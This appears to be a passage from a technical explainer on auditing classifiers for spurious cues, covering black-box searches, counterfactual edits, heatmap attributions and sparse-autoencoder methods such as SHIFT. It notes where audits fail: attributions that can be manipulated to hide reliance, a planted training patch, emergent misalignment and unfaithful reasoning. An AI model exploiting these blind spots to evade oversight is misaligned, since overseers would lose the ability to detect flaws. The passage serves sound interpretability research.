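An overseer who buys access to an image classifier may see only its output probabilities. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only these probabilities to search for cues the classifier relies on. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns its probability for the class under study. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds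 on two high-end processors, so one class can take four hours.

In the search, a standard classifier often gave "snorkel" a high probability for pictures of water, waves or sea animals, whether or not they contained a snorkel. Successive pictures differ in many ways at once, so for a counterfactual test an overseer would still have to compare otherwise identical pictures with and without the water.

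Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the cues they found were useful for retraining. They used two standard image collections: Waterbirds, which places birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and CelebA, which contains celebrities' faces. They used the words from the search to sort the training images into groups, then trained new classifiers to do well on whichever group they classified least accurately.

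| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| Groups from UNBOX | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Groups from true labels | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

The words worked almost as well as true labels. The search needed only queries, but the retraining needed the training images, which a customer would not have. Waterbirds is also an easy case because its cue is a background that anyone can name. The search did badly on "howler monkey", where many training pictures contain dense foliage with subtle textures that are hard to put into words.

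Even without such a search, simply querying a model repeatedly provably answers some questions about it better than common feature attributions do.

### How the tests fail

An edit can change more than its author intended. To demonstrate this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores. One misspelt review scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two scores would have attributed the two-point difference to the opening vowel.

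Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original property, and to compare the two rewrites:

effect = score(second rewrite) − score(first rewrite)

The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. The score's failure to return to −7.6 also reveals that rewriting had side effects. The correction works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those side effects simply add to the score. It would not work if, say, making a review negative also shortened it but making it positive did not lengthen it. Reber and colleagues also applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller preference for long answers than simple comparisons of long and short answers had suggested.

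Edits can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A pasted marker may have sharp edges or the wrong brightness, and the model may react to those flaws instead of the marker. If so, the control patch will probably change many answers as well, and real films with a marker will not show the same tendency. UNMASK's kind of screen is therefore worth running alongside the edits, because it uses natural examples. The screen alone may not separate a cue from whatever accompanies it, but the edits help with this by isolating the cue. If both methods indicate that the model relies on a cue, editing flaws or accompanying features are a much less likely explanation.

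If nobody thinks to test a cue, the test results won't reveal the omission. It tends to show up later, as errors at a new hospital that none of the tested cues explain. A partial solution is to have a program search for a small, meaningful change to the input that flips the model's answer, and then have a person look at what changed. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses this approach because it requires no list of cues in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two such searches on a classifier of smiling faces. One altered the mouth, while the other left the mouth alone and made a watermark more visible, which suggests that the model may use the watermark. The change has to be meaningful because imperceptible noise can also flip an answer, as work on adversarial examples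 showed.

Automated proposals also have gaps. UNMASK finds only cues that someone could write as code, which excludes topic and style. On CivilComments, its cues covered six of the eight identities that people had labelled in the data but missed "male" and "female".

Correlated cues can make a test overstate or understate a model's reliance on each one. When several cues occur in the same text, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured drop may exaggerate what each contributes. Removing exclamations along with other cues from toxic comments lowered BERT's probability by 24 points, but removing exclamations alone had no significant effect. Tests can understate reliance when cues are interchangeable. If a classifier outputs "pneumonia" whenever it detects either a marker or a ward's distinctive film border, removing only one of them from a film with both changes nothing, so neither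 cue appears to matter. Testing cues both separately and together exposes both errors, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

The same procedure applies to language models that reason in writing. A researcher can add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

### Where no test input can help

Gardner and colleagues point out that their contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given example but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every possible variation. Writing more variations reduces this problem, but it does not help with a cue that no one can change on its own. For example, the COVID-19 networks could detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, but no hospital can X-ray the same patient with a different sex and the same lungs. An image generator could produce an imitation of such an X-ray, but a radiologist would then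 have to judge whether every relevant sign of disease had survived the change. If the model uses signs that radiologists cannot see, they could not check whether those signs had been preserved.

In such cases, a model that relies on the patient's sex and one that relies on the lungs may give the same outputs on every input the overseer can test. The overseer would then need evidence other than those outputs to tell the models apart.

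## Auditing a classifier with feature attributions

A counterfactual test requires someone to name a cue and then edit it. Feature attributions seem to make both steps unnecessary. An auditor runs an X-ray through the classifier, computes a score for every pixel and displays the scores as a heatmap. If the pixels around a metal marker have high scores, the auditor may have found a cue that nobody suspected. How far the auditor can trust the heatmap depends on what the scores measure, which differs among the common methods.

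### What the methods compute

Let f(x) be the model's score for one class, such as pneumonia, on an input x with p features. The input gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes very slightly:

gradientⱼ = |∂f/∂xⱼ|

SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline b, often an all-black image. It follows a straight line from b to x and adds up the gradients on the way:

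IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It gives each feature the average change in the score when that feature's real value replaces its baseline value:

SHAPⱼ = Σ over S of w(S) · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

Here S runs over every set of features that excludes j. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S keep their real values and the others take baseline values, usually from the training data. The weights w(S) count every order in which the features can be restored equally.

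These three methods depend only on the model's outputs for real and altered inputs. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) also uses the network's internal activations. Someone collects images that contain a concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that don't. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations h(x) at one layer of the network, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, stands for "more tag". Then

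sensitivity(x) = ∇ₕ f(h(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this sensitivity is positive. The result is one number for a concept and a class, so there is no heatmap to look at, and someone has to think of the concept first.

A small example shows how the methods can disagree. Take the earlier classifier that reports pneumonia if it detects either a marker, m, or a film border, w. Let each run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), with

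f(m, w) = min(1, m + w)

On a film with both the marker and the border, m + w is 2 and the score is 1. Fading either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a film with neither feature to this one. The score rises along the first half of the line and stays flat along the second, so each feature gets 0.5. SHAP with the same baseline also gives each 0.5, because whichever feature is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing.

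The scores of 0.5 and 0 for the marker are both correct. But because either cue is enough on its own, removing the marker would not change the output by 0.5, and the score of 0 does not prove that the model ignores markers.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a case that accounts for much of the popularity of heatmap audits. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The paper compares a neural network with an older design, called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 percent.

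The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the model's score backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years that researchers had used the collection.

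The researchers then edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse. The heatmap had highlighted the tag, and these counterfactual tests confirmed that the older classifier relied on it.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, a method for sorting them. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, groups similar ones, and presents the few groups that stand apart most clearly. On the horse pictures it found four groups: a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. The tag was already known, but the sorting also led to the discovery that the neural network partly recognised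 aeroplanes by the padding the researchers had added to make pictures square. Around aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue, because it repeated the sky at the picture's edge. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, yet people had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used it.

Both cues suited the method well, since they occurred often and stayed near the edges of the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images, and in at least one class just 2 percent of the images went against the cue. They found that SpRAy worked poorly on such rare groups and on complex cues. In a classifier for blond hair, for example, the cue was the person's gender, which shows up in many small features of a face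 rather than in one place. For some datasets they obtained usable groups only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

A heatmap also cannot highlight something missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training pictures, and often mislabelled sheep without the patch as cows. A standard heatmap of one of these mistakes gave no hint of the patch, because the picture did not contain it. An auditor who does not know the cue may therefore look at many pictures that cannot reveal it.

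### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would help such an auditor. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers used a spurious score to sort the models into reliant and normal ones. In the bone-age task, for example, a reliant model had learned that a tag reading "MGH" meant the child had not reached puberty. The researchers had added the spurious signals themselves (a tag, a stripe or a blurred background), so they knew what a perfect heatmap would highlight.

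They compared heatmaps with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it to compute these measures:

- **Known cue:** how closely a reliant model's heatmap of an image with the cue resembles a perfect one that highlights only the cue. Higher is better.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely a reliant model's heatmap of an image without the cue resembles a normal model's heatmap of the same image. A high value means that the auditor would probably notice nothing wrong.
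- **False alarm:** how closely a normal model's heatmap of an image with the cue resembles a reliant model's. A high value means that the auditor might accuse a normal model.

A second version of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's heatmap with the perfect one. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against perfect heatmap |
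|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. It was the best at highlighting a known tag but also the most prone to false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type hardly respond to the network's later layers. The heatmaps these methods produce may therefore highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the model uses it.

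The other methods also produce false alarms. The first and last columns are directly comparable because both measure similarity to a heatmap that highlights only the tag. With input gradients, the reliant model scored 0.65 and the normal model 0.56. On dog breeds, the reliant model scored lower than the normal one, at 0.71 compared with 0.76. An auditor who saw a bright tag in such a heatmap would have learned almost nothing about which model produced it.

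The blurred background was even harder to detect. When the researchers knew to look for it, the known-cue measure was still between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but the figures support this less well. For three of the four methods, the measure was between 0.32 and 0.42 across the tasks, which is weak or barely more than weak similarity on the paper's own scale. So the heatmaps of normal and reliant models did differ, although people might not recognize the difference as a warning. It would help to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

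TCAV did better on false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of normal and reliant models did not differ significantly. The paper's third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given test image. It could reveal the tag if the auditor chose a test image with a tag and noticed tags in the top-ranked training images. With both methods, the auditor needed to suspect the tag already.

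### What 200 people made of the explanations

To find out whether explanations help people in practice, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). Some knew which cues to watch for and others did not. The median ratings were:

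| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group that was unaware of the cues reliably rejected the model that relied on them. Among the groups that knew about the cues, only the TCAV users did, with a median of 2, while the SmoothGrad users remained undecided at 3.

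The explanations did make people more doubtful of the reliant model, but not doubtful enough to reject it. Among people who were not told of any cue, those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the reliant model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw no explanation rated both at 4. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier would need a clearer answer. The median ratings are also coarse, and people who knew about the cues but saw no explanation rated the reliant model above the normal one.

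### Information that people do not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They first questioned the similarity measures by testing them on artificial heatmaps. On the known-cue measure, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, close to the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. On the cause-for-concern measure, where lower is better, ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996. A similarity score that counts as high for one set of images may therefore be uninformative for another. This weakens the conclusions based on the similarity measures but does not affect the user study.

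Their own test replaces the human auditor with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and then had to judge from a single explanation whether one of the remaining models was reliant. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The ranges below cover a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture:

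| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The most surprising results came from pictures that did not contain the cue and belonged to classes that had never appeared with it. For three-dimensional shapes, the second classifier could still, at least 98 percent of the time, use heatmaps of these pictures to identify models that relied on the cue. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such heatmaps that would have let a person identify those models.

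This shows that the information exists, but an auditor could not easily use it. The researchers trained the second classifier on 140 models whose reliance on the cue they already knew. Anyone able to train such models would already know the cue and could test for it directly. The experiment did not test whether the second classifier could recognise reliance on cues absent from its training data, which would be far more useful. The shapes were also much simpler than X-rays.

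Nobody appears to have repeated the user study, but newer work has tried to replace inspecting single heatmaps with statistics over many. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps by meaningful image regions, because a single heatmap may not reveal a shortcut that the model uses consistently. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses a significance test to compare three models' rankings across a whole dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) considers unknown cues that may vary from image to image, and checks whether intervening on the regions it identifies changes the model's performance. Checks of this last kind matter because a pattern that recurs across thousands of heatmaps can still mislead if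 the heatmaps misrepresent the model.

### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The methods in this family have two properties that seem desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

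Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and X is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a model's score depends only on the brightness m of a marker. An auditor has a film with m = 0.5 and uses a film with no marker as the baseline. Linearity allows the auditor to consider the marker by itself, and completeness then fixes its attribution at f(0.5) − f(0). Here are three possible models:

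| Model | Score at m = 0 | Score at m = 0.5 | Attribution | Near m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Flat |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Rising |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Rising, after a dip |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but only B responds if the marker becomes slightly brighter. Model C also responds, although its attribution is zero. The proof generalises this trick by showing that someone can leave a model's behaviour near the film unchanged and still give the attribution any value they like by changing the function further from the film.

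An auditor who has only the attribution must therefore accept a poor trade-off. Call the chance of correctly flagging a model that responds to the feature the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly clearing one that doesn't the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The result holds for any model class that is flexible enough in this way, including ordinary neural networks, and it extends from single features to groups of features.

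This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models that training produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were sometimes much better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image result is weaker evidence about hospital tags than it might seem, because the researchers changed one pixel at a time, and a tag covers many.

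The theorem still allows several ways of learning about a model. If the model is linear, these methods describe it correctly. The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It reliably shows how a model responds to sufficiently small changes. In the one-feature example, the attribution also correctly gives the effect of removing the marker entirely, but this can fail when features interact, as in the classifier with the film border.

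An auditor can also simply query the model. Suppose its output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output when the feature changes by up to δ. Trying n random values never flags a model that ignores the feature, and it catches one that responds with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a probability of about 92 percent. The number of queries grows quickly when the auditor has to search combinations of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. An auditor who already suspects a tag can avoid most of that search by pasting the whole tag in or painting it out.

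### When an attribution is worth computing

Attributions are best used to check a visible cue that someone can name. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them on images that contain the cue and for the class it accompanies. For the bone-age model, that means X-rays with the "MGH" tag and the score for children before puberty. Heatmaps of untagged hands, or of the score for another age group, could easily fail to reveal that the model relies on the tag. With TCAV, the auditor should likewise test "tag" as a concept against that class.

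Normal models can also produce heatmaps that highlight the tag, so the auditor should compare the heatmap with one from a model known not to use the tag, if one is available. Editing the tag in an image should then show whether the classifier uses it, as it did for the horse classifier. TCAV is especially useful when a clean edit is difficult, because it needs only a set of images with the cue and a set without it, which can show different patients.

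Heatmaps can also suggest cues to test, particularly if software sorts thousands of heatmaps first. But they are poor grounds for approving a model, because a cue it relies on may be absent from the images the auditor chose, or spread too thinly to notice. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate a model's attributions while leaving its predictions essentially unchanged, so a developer with something to hide could supply reassuring heatmaps.

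## Inspecting internal features when outputs cannot tell models apart

Two models are behaviourally identical if they give the same outputs on every input the overseer can test. Samuel Marks, lead author on the paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*, has precisely defined the problem of telling such models apart, which he calls discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers.

### The problem in its hard and relaxed versions

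Let D be all the inputs a classifier will eventually face, and Dₐ an ambiguous part of D from which the overseer can draw examples. Two classifiers agree on that part:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ

One of the two classifiers reaches its answers in the intended way and the other does not, so they give different answers on some examples in D outside Dₐ. The overseer has to work out which would be more accurate on the whole of D, and may do so by studying the classifiers' internal activations on examples from Dₐ.

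Suppose that every pneumonia film in a hospital has a marker, that no other film has one, and that the lung model never makes a mistake. The lung model and the marker model then give the same answer on every film. In the hard version of the problem, the overseer has no other X-rays but may use unrelated data, such as ordinary photographs. In the relaxed version, the overseer also gets films from a hospital that places markers at random. The two models disagree on many of these films, but the films come with no diagnoses to show which model is right.

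Accuracy, worst-group accuracy and counterfactual tests all compare outputs, and the models' outputs don't differ on Dₐ. An overseer who could paste a marker onto a film would have an input outside Dₐ and could use it to tell the models apart. The hard version of the problem therefore matters only where nobody can make such an input. Some researchers doubt this will happen often, because a developer willing to put a lot of effort into studying a model's internals could put the same effort into creating data that separate the cues.

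Marks replies that the structure of some tasks prevents this. For example, one model might answer questions truthfully while another gives the answer well-informed people believe. People can supply correct answers only to questions they can already answer, and the two models agree on those questions, so more effort only produces more questions that don't distinguish them.

### Splitting activations into features

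Looking inside a network is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activations in terms of units that are easier to read. It expresses each activation x as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present, which is zero for most features on any one input. The term b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. In the basic design, training minimises

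‖ε(x)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but reproduces the activation less accurately. Training needs no labels, and the resulting features have no names. A person has to guess what each one represents, usually by reading the passages of text on which it is most active.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and crowd workers found these features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

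The features are an incomplete inventory of what the network represents, and the inventory can vary between training runs. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues put the error term at 1 to 15 percent of the variation in activations, and nobody can inspect what it contains. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features.

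A feature can also fail to activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95 percent of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5 percent, because narrower features represent those words instead. An overseer who switched off a "female" feature with similar gaps would leave some of the cue in place.

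### SHIFT on the biographies task

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method called SHIFT. They tested it on the biographies described earlier, in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. They turned two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, into classifiers by training a final linear layer on this ambiguous set. To measure the results, they used a second, balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT itself never uses the balanced set.

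On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent. It had mostly learned to sort by gender. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. **Rank the features by causal effect.** Let m be the classifier's loss, −log C(y|x), which is low when it gives the labelled answer a high probability. The effect of a feature is m with the feature set to zero, minus m as normal, averaged over the ambiguous set. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effect from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's real value. This is integrated gradients applied to internal features instead of pixels. They kept the features above a threshold, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
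2. **Judge each feature.** A person looks at the text that most activates the feature and at the words it makes the model more likely to predict. For Pythia, the researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, mostly because they concerned gender. For Gemma, they rejected 43 of 46.
3. **Ablate the rejected features** by holding them at zero on every input.
4. **Retrain the final layer, if needed,** on the same ambiguous biographies, with the rejected features still switched off.

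The published version of the paper, from 2025, gives these accuracies on the balanced set:

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
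| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 in the gender columns. SHIFT brought both models close to that score, and after retraining, both matched the profession accuracy of classifiers trained on balanced data. Gender still predicted every label in the ambiguous biographies used for retraining, but the final layer hardly learned to use it again, presumably because the ablated features no longer supplied that information.

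The choice of features mattered, since ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced set to pick the neurons most responsible for gender, ablating those neurons raised Pythia's profession accuracy only to 75.5 percent and lowered Gemma's to 65.1 percent. Those neurons also carried information about profession.

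SHIFT looks less precise on Gemma than on Pythia. Ablation alone added 8.3 points to Gemma's profession accuracy, and retraining added another 19. The earlier version of the paper has the same figures for Pythia but no results for Gemma and no random control, so its readers could easily think retraining was an optional refinement.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) suggests that better autoencoders can partly replace retraining. It repeated the Pythia experiment with autoencoders specialised for a narrower kind of text. Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.5 percent with the specialised autoencoders and 76.0 percent with general-purpose ones. After retraining, the gap was half a percentage point.

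### Whether SHIFT solved the hard version

The experiment differs slightly from the problem Marks states, because it involved judging one classifier rather than comparing two. He expects that having an acceptable classifier to compare against would only make the task easier.

A more serious objection is that SHIFT may have had help similar to what the relaxed version of the problem provides. The autoencoders learned from general text, and people interpreted the features by reading passages from general text. Such text includes male nurses and female professors, and those examples may be what made the features readable.

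Marks thinks the ambiguous biographies would have been enough. Some of the features were active only on words like "she" and "her", and a person would notice that in biographies of female nurses too. Those biographies could not rule out a feature that is active on "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but he considers such a feature far-fetched.

Some features are harder to interpret than those for pronouns. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", with a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The difference matters because a "doctor" neuron would mean the model infers gender from profession,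 which an overseer might reject, while a "male" neuron would be no evidence of bias. Finding out which one it represents requires text about female doctors or about men who are not doctors.

### How easy the biographies task was

Researchers who later repeated the Pythia experiment found that most of SHIFT's success came from individual words. Ten of the 55 rejected features sit directly after the embedding, the step that looks up a vector for each word or word fragment before the model combines them in context. These features can represent little more than which words are present. The researchers ablated them separately from the other 45, and also tried deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the training biographies:

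| Change | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Ablate all 55 features | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Ablate only the 10 word-level features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablate only the other 45 features | 84 | 58.5 |
| Delete gendered words, no autoencoder | 93.7 | 89.2 |

The ten word-level features account for 23.7 of the 26.6 points gained by ablating all 55. Deleting the words did better still, and about as well as SHIFT with retraining, when the classifier was attached to an earlier layer of the model than in the original experiment. With the original layer, deletion gave 86.5 percent, still far above the starting point. In another model, a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7 percent after the same deletions, so the task hardly needs a language model.

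This shows that success on these biographies is weak evidence that SHIFT would work on cues that no list of words can capture. A developer who suspects that a model relies on gender can delete "she" and "Mrs", but there are no particular words to delete when the suspected cue is that an answer is flattering rather than true. The critics do not say that SHIFT fails, and this result does not show that it does.

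Marks accepts that the task was easier than he expected and is now less confident that SHIFT will work on harder ones. He still thinks the argument for it holds, because few other methods can remove a cue without labelled data that isolate it. He is also unsure whether looking inside a model is a good way to discover such a cue. One such method classifies texts by their similarity to named concepts. In the original experiment, it reached 83.3 percent with Pythia and 90.2 percent with Gemma, below SHIFT with retraining in both cases.

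### Harder and larger tests

Judging 67 features by hand takes time, so later work automated that step to test many autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tried two substitutes for the human judge. One used a language model to decide which features were unrelated to the intended concept. The other selected the features that a second classifier, trained to predict the cue, depended on most.

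*SAEBench* adopted the second substitute for a score called spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues used four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of product categories, with the sentiment of the review as the cue. They trained a classifier on data in which cue and label always coincided, ablated a fixed number of features, and computed

score = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_ideal − A_original)

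where each A is accuracy on balanced data and the ideal classifier learned from labels for the intended concept. A score of 1 means that ablation closed the whole gap. By this formula, SHIFT before retraining would score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

This test is harder for the autoencoder because it covers more concepts, but easier for the overseer because a classifier for the cue selects the features. That requires knowing the cue and having labels for it, which the hard version of the problem rules out. The score measures whether an autoencoder has separated two concepts, not whether a person could recognise which features to reject.

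The separation was often poor, and for most designs it got worse as the autoencoders grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger autoencoder splits one broad feature into many narrow ones, so ablating a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. One design, Matryoshka, learns broad and narrow features together in nested levels. It had the best scores on Gemma-2-2B and generally improved with size, but it had no such advantage on a much smaller model.

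Chanin found that the score is unreliable. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and constructed a perfect one that read off the true features. With ten features ablated, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the score and one measure of true quality. This may be because the test always removes the full number of features, even when one feature encodes the whole cue and the others are used legitimately.

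Chanin advises against using the score, though *Aligned Training* (2026), a proposal for training better autoencoders, still reports it. Researchers therefore lack a dependable way to tell which autoencoder would work best with SHIFT. In Chanin's audit, ablating ten features of a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B closed only about 17 percent of the gap on average. Ablating 500 closed 35 percent, but no person could carefully judge that many features for every classifier. These tests used one layer and no retraining, so they understate what the full SHIFT procedure might achieve.

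*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows, for each feature of a text classifier, the passages that activate it and how the feature's activation strength relates to the predicted class. A user can also type in a new sentence to see whether it activates the feature. This lets an overseer test a guess about what a feature means before ablating it.

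Concept ablation fine-tuning moves the ablation into training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) first looked for directions in a language model's activations that stood for unwanted concepts. During further training, they removed the part of each activation h that lay along such a direction v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v, where v has length 1

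The model then had to learn the new task without using the concept. One of the three tests was on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these harmful answers to about a tenth without changing the training data or worsening performance on the narrow task.

Harmful answers matter more to an overseer of language models than a nurse's gender, and deleting a list of words would do little to prevent them. The result is good evidence that ablation can steer what a model learns. But the researchers already knew what kind of behaviour they wanted to prevent, and it was visible in the outputs, so the experiment did not test whether a person could find an unwanted concept that no output had revealed.

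### When the features are as hard to judge as the models

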